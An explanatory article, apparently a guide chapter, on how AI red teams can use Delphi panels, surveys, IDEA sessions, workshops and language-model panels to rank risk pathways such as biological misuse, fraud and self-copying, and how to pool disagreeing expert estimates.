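Groupthink, a term associated with the psychologist Irving Janis, occurs when members of a group agree because they feel pressure to be united, and so don't examine alternatives. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes groups that care more about cohesion than accuracy and so make overconfident decisions, citing the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A red team would fall into groupthink if several members privately doubted the rank of the biological pathway but kept quiet because the company had already announced the test.

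Deference to status can distort a ranking even when experts are willing to disagree openly. A junior analyst may sincerely change a rating because a famous virologist sounded certain. Bolger and colleagues note that groups sometimes follow their most dogmatic or dominant members instead of the most knowledgeable. Hiding names removes only part of this influence if members can still see how confident their colleagues are. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright warn that a panellist's confidence may signal status without being a valid sign of expertise.

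Ten experts who have never met will make the same mistake if they all learned it from the same report. Anonymity can't prevent this, because the mistake doesn't come from social pressure. In one documented case, SaferAI's cyber scenarios inherited the gaps in Google DeepMind's list of attack types. Discussion may not fill such gaps, because groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. If only one member has heard of a new kind of fraud, they may never mention it.

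### How influence affects accuracy

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a very mild form of social influence. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how long the Swiss-Italian border is and how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. After each round, students saw the group's average answer for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two.

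Lorenz and colleagues found that when students could see each other's answers, the spread within the group shrank sharply, but the group's collective error barely fell. These students also became more confident than students who couldn't. For each group of 12 answers, the researchers counted how many fell above and below the truth and took the smaller number. The highest possible score is six, and social influence lowered it by about one. An outsider using the range of answers to locate the truth would therefore have been more likely to look in the wrong place.

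For example, suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 30, and they answer 10, 20 and 45, which average 25. After seeing one another's answers, they change to 24, 25 and 26. Each person is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 25 and the range no longer includes 30. Lorenz and colleagues use the general rule that the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their answers. Here, that is 241.7 − 216.7 = 25 in the first round and 25.7 − 0.7 = 25 in the second.

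The Zurich students saw numbers without reasons. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) suspected that this explained the result, so in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* they let participants discuss the questions. They gave 16 questions to undergraduates in three conditions of 92 to 96 people each. In one condition, participants answered twice on their own. In the other two, they answered privately, discussed the question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answered privately again. The researchers paid participants for their own accuracy in one discussion condition and for their group's accuracy in the other.

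People who answered twice alone did not become more accurate on any question, while in both discussion conditions the second answers were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions. Among people paid for group accuracy, the median error for the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet) fell from 2,093 feet to 948 feet after discussion. Their median error for the share of Americans with a pet stayed at 23 percentage points, evidently because the group had no useful information to exchange.

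These percentages measure individuals' accuracy, whereas Lorenz and colleagues measured the accuracy of the group's combined answer. Individuals can improve just by moving toward each other's answers, as the three-person example shows, so the two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Gürçay and colleagues still give a good reason to let experts exchange arguments once each has written down their own answer.

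Starting opinions also matter. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling paper, calls the question of whether influence helps or harms ill-defined, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the outset. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) found support for a similar view by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few first estimates were far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, since those estimates would have pulled up a plain average. Equal influence worked better when there were no such extreme estimates.

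Almaatouq and colleagues studied only numerical questions with a true answer, so applying their result to pathway ratings is a guess. Ratings on a scale from one to nine can't include extreme outliers, which suggests that a dominant expert would do little to improve them. A dominant expert might help when the group estimates deaths or dollars, where one answer can be a thousand times larger than another.

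### Conformity between Delphi rounds

A Delphi panel hides who gave each answer but still tells members what most of the others think. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) tested how strongly this influences people who know the subject. He asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes and gave them a false group answer. Most tended to move their estimates towards it.

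The schizophrenia studies by Barrios and colleagues show the pattern in real panels. In the second round, each professional judged 160 to 184 aspects of patients' lives as relevant or not. In the third, they saw their own earlier answers and the percentage of the panel that had called each aspect relevant. The 628 people who completed both rounds changed 11.2% of roughly 107,600 ratings. Support usually rose for items that at least 75% of the panel had called relevant and usually fell for the rest.

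The averages that Barrios and colleagues report also allow a rough calculation of how many ratings changed sides. Where support for an item was at least 75%, about 12% of the ratings disagreed with the majority, and 46% of those switched to the majority's side. Only about 4% of the majority's ratings switched to the minority's side. Some of this difference would have appeared without any influence, because people correct careless slips when they answer a question again, and a slip is more likely to put a rating in the minority. No comparison group repeated the questions without feedback. The organisers had also asked for as short a list as was practical, which may explain why items with middling support lost some of it.

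These studies can't show whether the changes were improvements, because judgements of relevance to treatment can't be checked against a correct answer. They do suggest that the feedback can affect a close decision. For example, if the organisers of the twelve-pathway exercise report that 80% of the panel put fraud in the top three, the announcement may help keep it there.

### The dispute over biological weapons

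Some critics of AI risk research think the field shares an assumption of this kind about biological weapons. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence on two threat models. In one, a language model helps someone find information and plan an attack. In the other, specialised AI tools help to design a harmful biological agent. They judged the existing studies to be early-stage, often speculative, or limited in method and openness. Their main objection is that getting information is an early step towards an attack, and they knew of no study linking better access to it with success at later steps.

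Peppin and colleagues also noticed that AI safety papers and research on biorisk management seldom cite each other, and that much of the evidence comes from computer science. This is their strongest support for the claim that the community is closed, though they give no citation counts. They still regarded biological harm from AI as a future risk, called dismissing it irresponsible, and asked for analysis of the whole chain, from the first idea to release. Their evidence came from models of 2024 and earlier.

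The laboratory practitioners Olvera interviewed consider biological weapons hard to make. She adds that they are also bad weapons, because an attacker can neither time nor aim them well. Someone who wants to cause harm usually has cheaper and more predictable means, and AI makes those easier too. In her account, AI researchers begin with the ways a model could help an attacker, while practitioners begin with what stops an attack. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would start with half the problem. Practitioners also disagree among themselves. Two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

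Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the best-known argument on the other side. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he worries that many malicious but otherwise average people exist, and that if they gained an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it." Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that people with the skill don't necessarily want to use such a weapon. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet attacks are extremely rare.

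The doctorates show that skilled people rarely have the motive. They don't show how many people have the motive and lack only the skill, which is the group that concerns Amodei. The practitioners reply that such people would also lack much else, including equipment and hands-on experience, which a chatbot can't supply. So the disagreement is largely about whether a lack of skill or something else now holds attackers back, and a panel could ask about that directly.

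Experts with the same beliefs about biology could also rank the pathway differently. One might accept the practitioners' low estimate of likelihood but still rank the pathway high by putting severity and irreversibility first, as Pannu and colleagues do. Another might multiply likelihood by severity and rank it lower.

Experts might also disagree about which AI system to test. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks believes that AI tools already outdo experts at some design tasks, but that any route to an AI-designed virus still needs a trained technician. He also considers specialised tools more important than the leading chatbots, and Peppin and colleagues likewise wanted more attention on models built for biology. A red team that tests only a chatbot could therefore be testing the wrong system. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to operate the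 specialised tools for their users within a few years, which would make frontier models part of the route to an AI-designed virus again.

Several of the recorded connections in this community link people who disagree about the risk. They evidently read one another's drafts, which suggests that the community is not closed. Peppin and colleagues thank Moulange for his comments, and Olvera thanks Manheim. One of Olvera's two estimators works at RAND, which ran one of the experiments that Peppin and colleagues reviewed. The critics have interests as well, since *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has several co-authors who worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral.

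Olvera asserts that advocacy and policy organisations have incentives to focus on worst cases. She may be right, but she does not measure the effect. Showing that the priority given to biology is distorted would require a comparison, such as having a panel of outsiders rate the same pathways from the same evidence. If they ranked biology much lower, the difference would need explaining.

### Contractors with several clients

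Overlap among contractors is easier to document. Peppin and colleagues compared four red-team studies of biological risk and found that one company, Gryphon Scientific (bought by Deloitte in April 2024), was involved in three of them, for RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the errors in those three studies had a correlation of 0.5, the studies would together provide as much information as one and a half independent studies.

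Yet the overlap does not explain the alarm, because the three studies involving Gryphon reported either minor uplift or no statistically significant uplift. The study with the most worrying conclusion had no outside contractor and no comparison with ordinary internet access. If a common method biased the three results, it could as easily have made them too reassuring.

SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations. It had already received an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that also includes SaferAI. It plans to integrate its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and to measure human experts' performance for comparison.

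Clients who rely on the same test can compare their results and take up less of a small number of specialists' time, but they would also share the test's omissions. Two governments hired SecureBio, but correlated error is only an inference from those two contracts. Someone could check it by giving the same threat model to SecureBio and to an unconnected team, then comparing the test cases they write.

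### What a team can do about it

Private first estimates have the best experimental support, because Gürçay and colleagues found that answers improved when people answered alone, discussed the question and answered alone again. The team should keep the first answers and publish their spread beside the spread of the final answers. Lorenz and colleagues showed that the final range can be narrow simply because people have seen one another's answers.

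The feedback experts receive can also affect their accuracy. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) gave two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and varied what people saw before they revised their answers. Showing people where their own answer stood within the group, in addition to the usual median and quartiles, did not improve accuracy further. Adding a relevant fact improved it significantly. When experts are choosing between testing for fraud and testing for self-copying, a new incident report or benchmark result is therefore likely to be more useful to them than the percentage who favour each.

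Assigned dissent means telling one member to argue against the emerging ranking. This gives a doubter an excuse to speak, which should help reduce groupthink. But neither Lorenz and colleagues nor Gürçay and colleagues tested it, and the other members may discount objections they know were assigned. A dissenter from the same community may also know nothing that the others don't, so assigning the role does little to reduce reliance on shared sources.

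Separate panels address shared sources more directly. Barrios and colleagues ran a separate panel for each of five professions, and in the final round these ranged from 36 social workers to 303 psychiatrists. A red team could manage two panels of five, one recruited through the developer and the other through professional bodies with no ties to it. The panels need not be large. In a forecasting experiment by Bolger and colleagues, group size affected how often people changed their minds but not how much they improved. If both panels rank fraud third, the team has better grounds for testing it than if a single panel of ten had agreed on that rank. No experiment described here shows that separate panels rank hazards more accurately, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic of correlated errors.

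The evidence for using outside reviewers is slight and comes from the one expert who caught the errors that SaferAI had planted. Whoever reviews the panel's ranking should come from a group that the panel lacks, such as laboratory staff or fraud detectives. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an article on surveys and Delphi studies, warns that panellists can rely too heavily on early results instead of assessing the evidence themselves. A reviewer who sees the panel's ranking first could do the same. The team should therefore send the reviewer the list of pathways and the evidence, ask what is missing and which three pathways to test, and only then reveal the ranking.

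## Running the Delphi panel, survey or workshop

Once the red team has twelve pathways, agreed criteria and a group of experts, it can start asking questions. Delphi panels, surveys and workshops treat the answers differently, but all three depend on what the experts read and practise beforehand, and organisers who rushed this preparation have had to discard answers.

### Before the first answer

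Every expert should read the same set of documents, called the briefing pack, before answering. Otherwise, two experts may disagree only because they read different things. For the twelve pathways, the pack would contain a short threat model of each, the criteria, the period the estimates cover, the baseline for measuring uplift, and the relevant benchmark results and incident reports.

The pack also has to state the conditions behind each question. Otherwise, experts who don't ask about them will make assumptions that the organisers don't know about. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a SaferAI pilot that preceded the organisation's scenario method. The researchers asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI model's help. The specialists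 wanted to know how well the target was defended, how skilled the group was at using such models, and how long it had.

Next, the experts answer practice questions, which have the same form as the real ones but have answers that the organisers already know. Experts can then see whether they have understood the scale and whether their ranges are too narrow. The SaferAI pilot had only a brief warm-up discussion. The organisers learned from talking to participants afterwards that two of the nine had misread the question, and had to discard both sets of answers. A practice question might have exposed the misunderstanding in time to correct it.

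The organisers also need a trial run. Before their large Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) watched six experts think aloud as they completed the questionnaire. The experts objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, and the researchers raised it to $100 billion.

Each expert then answers alone and in writing, with a reason for each answer.

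### A Delphi panel, round by round

In each round after the first, Delphi panellists see the group's anonymous feedback beside their own earlier rating. They then either keep the rating or change it and explain why.

The organisers should decide before the first round when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds or stop once the ratings have settled. The team with twelve pathways could sensibly stop when the same three rank highest in two successive rounds, or after four rounds at the latest. Waiting for everyone to agree is riskier, because repeated rounds may just wear down the dissenters. The final record should include every rating from every round and the reason for it, so that later readers can see who changed their ratings and why.

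Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Their panel of 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks. According to the study's project page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. Experts rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

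For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The middle level, "substantial", meant up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Dividing points lets an expert show that a risk will probably do moderate damage but might do enormous damage, which a single score would not show. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the top two levels, where a loss of $50 billion would fall, because they raised the upper threshold without adding a level.

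The experts did all this twice. They first assumed business as usual, with no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assumed that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with practical mitigations |
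|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The order of these five means almost nothing, since only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first from the last. The intervals indicate how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether all such experts share an error. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and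 that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, a loss of 21%. If those who left tended to hold minority views, the final figures would overstate how much the experts agreed. The article doesn't report how far ratings moved between rounds, but someone may be able to calculate this from the researchers' published data. The result would be hard to interpret, because the organisers saved the experts time by filling in their earlier answers for them in later rounds. Keeping a rating took no effort, so an unchanged rating might reflect either conviction or fatigue.

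### Whether such broad risks can direct a red team

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that two of their categories, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", overlap. They intended the weapons category to cover people who use AI as a tool for attack, and the capabilities category to cover what an AI system can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own aims or an accident. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Yet they write in their supplement that they chose this list partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive. A red team that simply took the top three risks could use two of its three places on the same harm.

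Red teams cannot test two of the other leading risks, competitive dynamics and power centralization. Both concern the behaviour of companies, governments and markets, so prompting a model will not show, for example, whether it causes a race between developers.

The remaining categories are too broad. The weapons and cyberattacks category ranges from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, and it includes both network intrusion and the biological pathway from the list of twelve. The red team had trouble choosing between telephone fraud and autonomous self-copying, and the Delphi results are of little help with that choice. Self-copying belongs to the dangerous capabilities category, which was rated highly, while fraud has its own category, which did not reach the top five. But dangerous capabilities also covers weapons development, manipulation and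 hacking, and its high rating may come entirely from those.

A red team can therefore use a ranking at this level to check whether its list has missed a whole area, but not to choose three pathways out of twelve. Saeri and colleagues accepted broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened a panel that also rated who was vulnerable and who was responsible. They suggest examining the variation within the highest-priority risks next.

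The written comments are more useful to a red team than the averages. Commenting on AI systems that pursue their own goals, one expert predicted that by 2030 models would be able to complete 40 to 80 hours of engineering work unaided, which would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. A tester could begin to design a test around that prediction because it includes a capability, a scale and a consequence.

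### A survey

A survey ends once the experts have given their private answers. The organisers send the same pack and practice questions, collect one set of ratings with reasons, and close the survey on an announced date. Many people won't reply, so the organisers should report how many they asked. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) took part.

They also asked the panel something close to a plain survey question. Everyone saw all 24 risks, including those outside their expertise, and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. Of these, only weapons and cyberattacks also ranked in the top three for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

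The same panel gave two different top threes, depending on the question and on who could answer it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the panelists' own fields may have stood out to them, or that panelists care about things the severity scale leaves out. A red team that asks only "What worries you most?" will get a different list from one that asks about expected harm. A team with room for only two questions should ask for the expected harm of each pathway, then ask which three it should test. Where the answers differ, the reasons may reveal a consideration missing from the criteria.

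### The IDEA protocol and the Cybench pilot

In the IDEA protocol, experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then privately revise them. A moderator leads the discussion, and the experts can see one another's first estimates. The discussion is meant to clarify the wording of the questions, share evidence and test arguments, and the experts don't have to agree. The organisers then combine the revised estimates mathematically. The protocol has only two rounds of estimates, so it needs no rule for when to stop.

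In the SaferAI pilot, Murray and colleagues used structured expert elicitation to connect a benchmark with a real-world harm. The benchmark, Cybench, is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five puzzles relevant to malware development, with fastest solving times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. They told the experts that a criminal group attacking a large company had a 25% chance of creating and deploying its malware without AI, a figure that came from professional forecasters in another study. As in SaferAI's later method, the experts treated each puzzle as the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help.

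The organisers invited twenty people. Eleven accepted, but two dropped out. The other nine met online for two hours in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. They had fifteen minutes for each puzzle, with seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for revision. Two people left after the first hour. The organisers excluded two others who had misread the question, which left seven sets of estimates for the two easiest puzzles and five for the rest.

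The published estimates make it possible to compare the groups before and after each discussion. These are simple averages, in per cent:

| Fastest human time | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.8 | 27.0 |
| 42 minutes | 43.0 | 41.5 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7 | 58.3 | 33.5 | 33.0 |
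| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0 | 71.7 | 37.5 | 38.0 |

On the hardest puzzle, everyone in Group A ended between 70% and 75%, and both remaining members of Group B ended at 38%. The groups never met, so discussion could not close this gap. On the four-hour puzzle, the gap between the groups grew from about 18 points to 25. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported close agreement on either roughly 72% or 38%, depending on who happened to be in it.

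Group A reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained puzzle and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such puzzles won't help, because the experts disagree about how to interpret the results. They recommend evaluations closer to the real task, such as uplift studies. The disagreement is the pilot's most valuable finding for a red team because it identifies what to test, which is whether success on isolated puzzles carries over to a long, untidy job.

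The combined estimates of the criminals' chance of success were much less informative, at 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that had mastered Cybench.

Participants also recorded their reasons unevenly. One member of Group B changed their answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion but wrote no explanation, so nobody can tell whether they had misread the question or heard a good argument. Another, explaining a first estimate for the last puzzle, cited the discussion as a reason to think more about realism and less about difficulty, which shows that the group had already influenced the "private" estimates by then.

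Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate each time, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the puzzles would reduce this pressure but make it harder for participants to keep their answers consistent. Murray and colleagues would give experts more time and a more detailed scenario, including whether the model can solve a puzzle reliably or has solved it only once.

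### A workshop on future crime

A threat-model workshop should also start with each participant privately writing down a few scenarios. Small groups of people from different professions then develop the scenarios, challenge them and add new ones. If the organisers want a ranking, participants rate the finished scenarios at the end, preferably alone. The workshop ends at a scheduled time, and someone needs to write down the arguments as people make them.

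University College London held an early exercise of this kind in February 2019. The 31 participants were 14 academics, ten people from government, defence and the police, and seven from private companies. They spent two days considering how criminals might use or attack AI. The organisers had collected examples of such crimes from research, news and fiction. In each session they briefed the participants on one theme, such as fake content or autonomous vehicles, and groups of four to six then rated the crimes and added their own.

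The groups rated each crime separately on four dimensions:

- Harm to victims or society.
- Criminal profit, which included any criminal aim, such as terror, as well as money.
- Achievability, given the technology and data that the crime would need.
- Defeatability, with a higher rating for crimes that are harder to prevent or detect.

The groups rated the crimes using a simplified form of Q-sorting, in which people place cards on a grid with a fixed number of spaces in each column. The grid had 16 spaces in seven columns, with one space in each end column and four in the middle column. Each group could therefore rate only one crime as the most harmful, and the groups spent little time on fine distinctions between crimes in the middle. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3 and averaged the six groups' results.

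They then added achievability to defeatability, added harm to profit, and took the lower of the two sums as the crime's overall score. For example, a crime with 2 for harm, 1 for profit, −2 for achievability and 0 for defeatability would score −2, the lower of −2 and 3. A crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank high, so a disaster that seemed very hard to bring about would rank lower.

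Imitating people's voices and faces ranked highest, with high ratings on all four dimensions. The other five crimes in the highest band were attacks with driverless vehicles, phishing messages tailored to each victim, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Forgery of art and music ranked last. Participants also rated AI-assisted stalking low because they saw it as a crime against one person at a time. That rating reflects a judgement about how to weigh a grave harm to one person against smaller harms to many, which readers who saw only the final list would miss.

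The exercise had weaknesses that a red team can avoid. The groups decided their ratings through discussion, which produced six joint opinions instead of 31 private ones, too few to analyse their differences in detail. The organisers kept no systematic record of the arguments and later had to report the participants' views from memory. The participants also followed the news during the workshop, when a story broke about a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release. The story strengthened the case for rating fake news as achievable.

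The exercise produced a ranking but no test cases. Its organisers suggested that others might focus on crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat, and they described no plan to test an AI system. Microsoft's red team later built an automated telephone scam that resembles the top-ranked crime, but the resemblance is not evidence that anyone followed the ranking.

The sorting method would still suit the team with twelve pathways. A grid with columns of one, two, six, two and one has three spaces in its top two columns, so each expert would have to choose three pathways but could sort the other nine roughly. If experts fill in their grids privately, the team can count how many gave the third space to fraud and how many gave it to self-copying.

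### Panels of language models

Like SaferAI, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried language models in place of experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, a model plays each of five experts, with a different professional background written into each prompt. Another model acts as the organiser, summarising the anonymous answers and reasons before the next round.

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether such panels give sensible estimates, using three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the descriptions and scores of the others. The correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The average error was about five percentage points, whereas guessing the average of the other agents would have given errors of 12 to 20 points. One open model, Llama-4 Maverick, did worse on Cybench,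 with a correlation of 0.74.

Lorenz and Fritz also removed information to see what the estimates depended on. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Restoring the agents' names recovered most of the accuracy. They take this as evidence that the panel uses relevant information, as a reliable estimator should.

The results are impressive, but they don't validate estimates of harm that nobody has observed. Filling a gap in a table of scores is much easier than estimating the chance that a criminal with a new model will succeed against a defended company. The benchmark panel could see how similar agents had done on the same tasks. On one benchmark, its largest deviation came when the hidden agent was better than all those the panel had seen, so the panel had to extrapolate. A red team testing a new frontier model will often have to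 do the same.

Lorenz and Fritz call accuracy on known quantities a necessary condition for reliability, but an estimator that meets it may still be wrong about everything else. Waiting for events wouldn't settle the question either, because one company suffering such an attack is compatible with an underlying success rate of 2% or 60%. The panel's ranges contained the true benchmark score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so its stated uncertainty needs caution even where the answers are known.

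The benchmark experiment also used a single round without feedback. Its high correlations therefore reflect the information the models already had about AI agents and aren't evidence that the Delphi procedure improved anything.

Comparison with people offers weaker support. Lorenz and Fritz repeated three human studies, including the Cybench pilot, and report agreement on most quantities. In the pilot, according to an earlier version of their paper, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of Group A, and Claude Opus 4.1 within 12.8, generally with higher estimates. But a panel that agrees closely with Group A must disagree with Group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

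Five personas may also amount to little more than one expert. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five specialists with five copies of the same forecaster, the estimates changed by only two to three points on average. They concluded that the procedure's structure matters more than the personas. Another explanation is that the same model makes the same mistakes in every persona. If the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.9, five would count as about 1.1 independent experts by the formula for shared errors.

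Language-model panels are more convincing as preparation for human panels. In one of the repeated studies, on ransomware, the models' estimates differed systematically from the experts'. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasons and traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question. When they asked again with clearer wording, the estimates became consistent. A red team could test its briefing pack on such a panel and fix any question that the personas interpret differently before experts see it. The team could also rerun the panel after a new benchmark result to see which pathways people might need to reassess.

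### Time, cost and what comes out

Lorenz and Fritz say that a three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, ten experts who each spent two hours on each of the three rounds would cost $18,000, excluding the organisers' pay. The other figures in the table come mainly from the exercises described above, and preparation would add to all of them.

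| Format | Time | Cost in expert effort | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Three to four months for three rounds | Several hours from each expert, spread over the rounds | Ratings, their spread and written reasons, with a record of changes |
| Survey | About a month for one round | One questionnaire for each person | A distribution of opinion, with no replies to objections |
| IDEA protocol | Two hours for five estimates in the Cybench pilot | $200 for each expert who could accept payment | Numerical estimates before and after discussion, with the main arguments |
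| Workshop | Two days at University College London | 62 person-days for 31 people | New scenarios and a rough ranking |
| Language-model panel | Much faster than a human panel | None for the estimates, but people must prepare and check them | Estimates that the team can rerun with different evidence |

A Delphi is slow, which is a problem for a red team that may receive a model only weeks before release. Between releases, the team with twelve pathways could hold a short workshop to look for missing pathways and then run a Delphi to rate them all. When the new model arrives, the team would need new estimates only for fraud and self-copying, the two pathways on either side of the cutoff. An IDEA session could provide those in an afternoon, with two groups working separately in case discussion leads one of them to a false consensus.

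## Combining the judgements when experts disagree

After the last round, the red team has several estimates for each pathway and usually wants a single estimate. The rule it uses to combine them can determine which pathway it tests, even if no expert changes an answer.

### Three averages, two rankings

Suppose a red team can test only one more pathway and must choose between A and B. Six experts estimate the chance that releasing the new model without safeguards would lead to serious harm through each pathway. Their estimates are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 per cent for A, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 10 and 20 per cent for B.

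With an even number of answers, the median is the midpoint of the middle two. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. The team multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

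odds: o = p / (1 − p)

pooled odds: O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this method averaging log odds.

| Rule | Pathway A | Pathway B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 0.2% | A |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 0.7% | A |
| Mean | 2% | 5.1% | B |

The rules give similar results for A because the experts gave similar answers. For B, the highest result is about 25 times the lowest. The median would stay at 0.2% even if the two most worried experts had answered 90%. This protects it from a wild guess, but also means a well-founded alarm from a third of the panel has no effect. The mean depends almost entirely on those two experts, whose answers make up 30 of the 30.6 percentage points in the sum. The geometric mean of odds depends on the ratios between answers, so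 four answers near zero pull it down strongly.

### The argument over means and odds

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean as a quick rule. Suppose one of the six experts has taken all the evidence into account, the others have nothing to add, and nobody knows which expert that is. Each answer then has a one in six chance of being the right one to use, so the overall probability is exactly the mean. The essay also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds. Expected loss doubles when the probability doubles, so a 10% answer from someone who may be right deserves attention however small the other answers are.

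Its more technical objection is that averaging odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each a third. One reply is to rescale the results to total 100%, but then the figure for one event depends on whether the experts were also asked about the others.

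Very low answers can also greatly distort the geometric mean of odds. If one of the experts who gave B 0.1% had said one in a million instead, the mean would fall only from 5.10% to 5.08%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.7% to 0.2%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other five experts believed.

Readers of the essay replied with a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader kept the same numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. Here the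 tenth person's estimate is the best, but you couldn't tell that from the estimates alone, because they are the same in both cases.

One reader also simulated experts who had all watched the same situation develop but had stopped watching at different, unknown times. Averaging log odds did better in that simulation because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more. The reader also reported that averaging log odds or taking the median worked better for single yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Those questions have known outcomes and many forecasters, whereas a red team has six experts and may never learn whether an untested pathway was dangerous.

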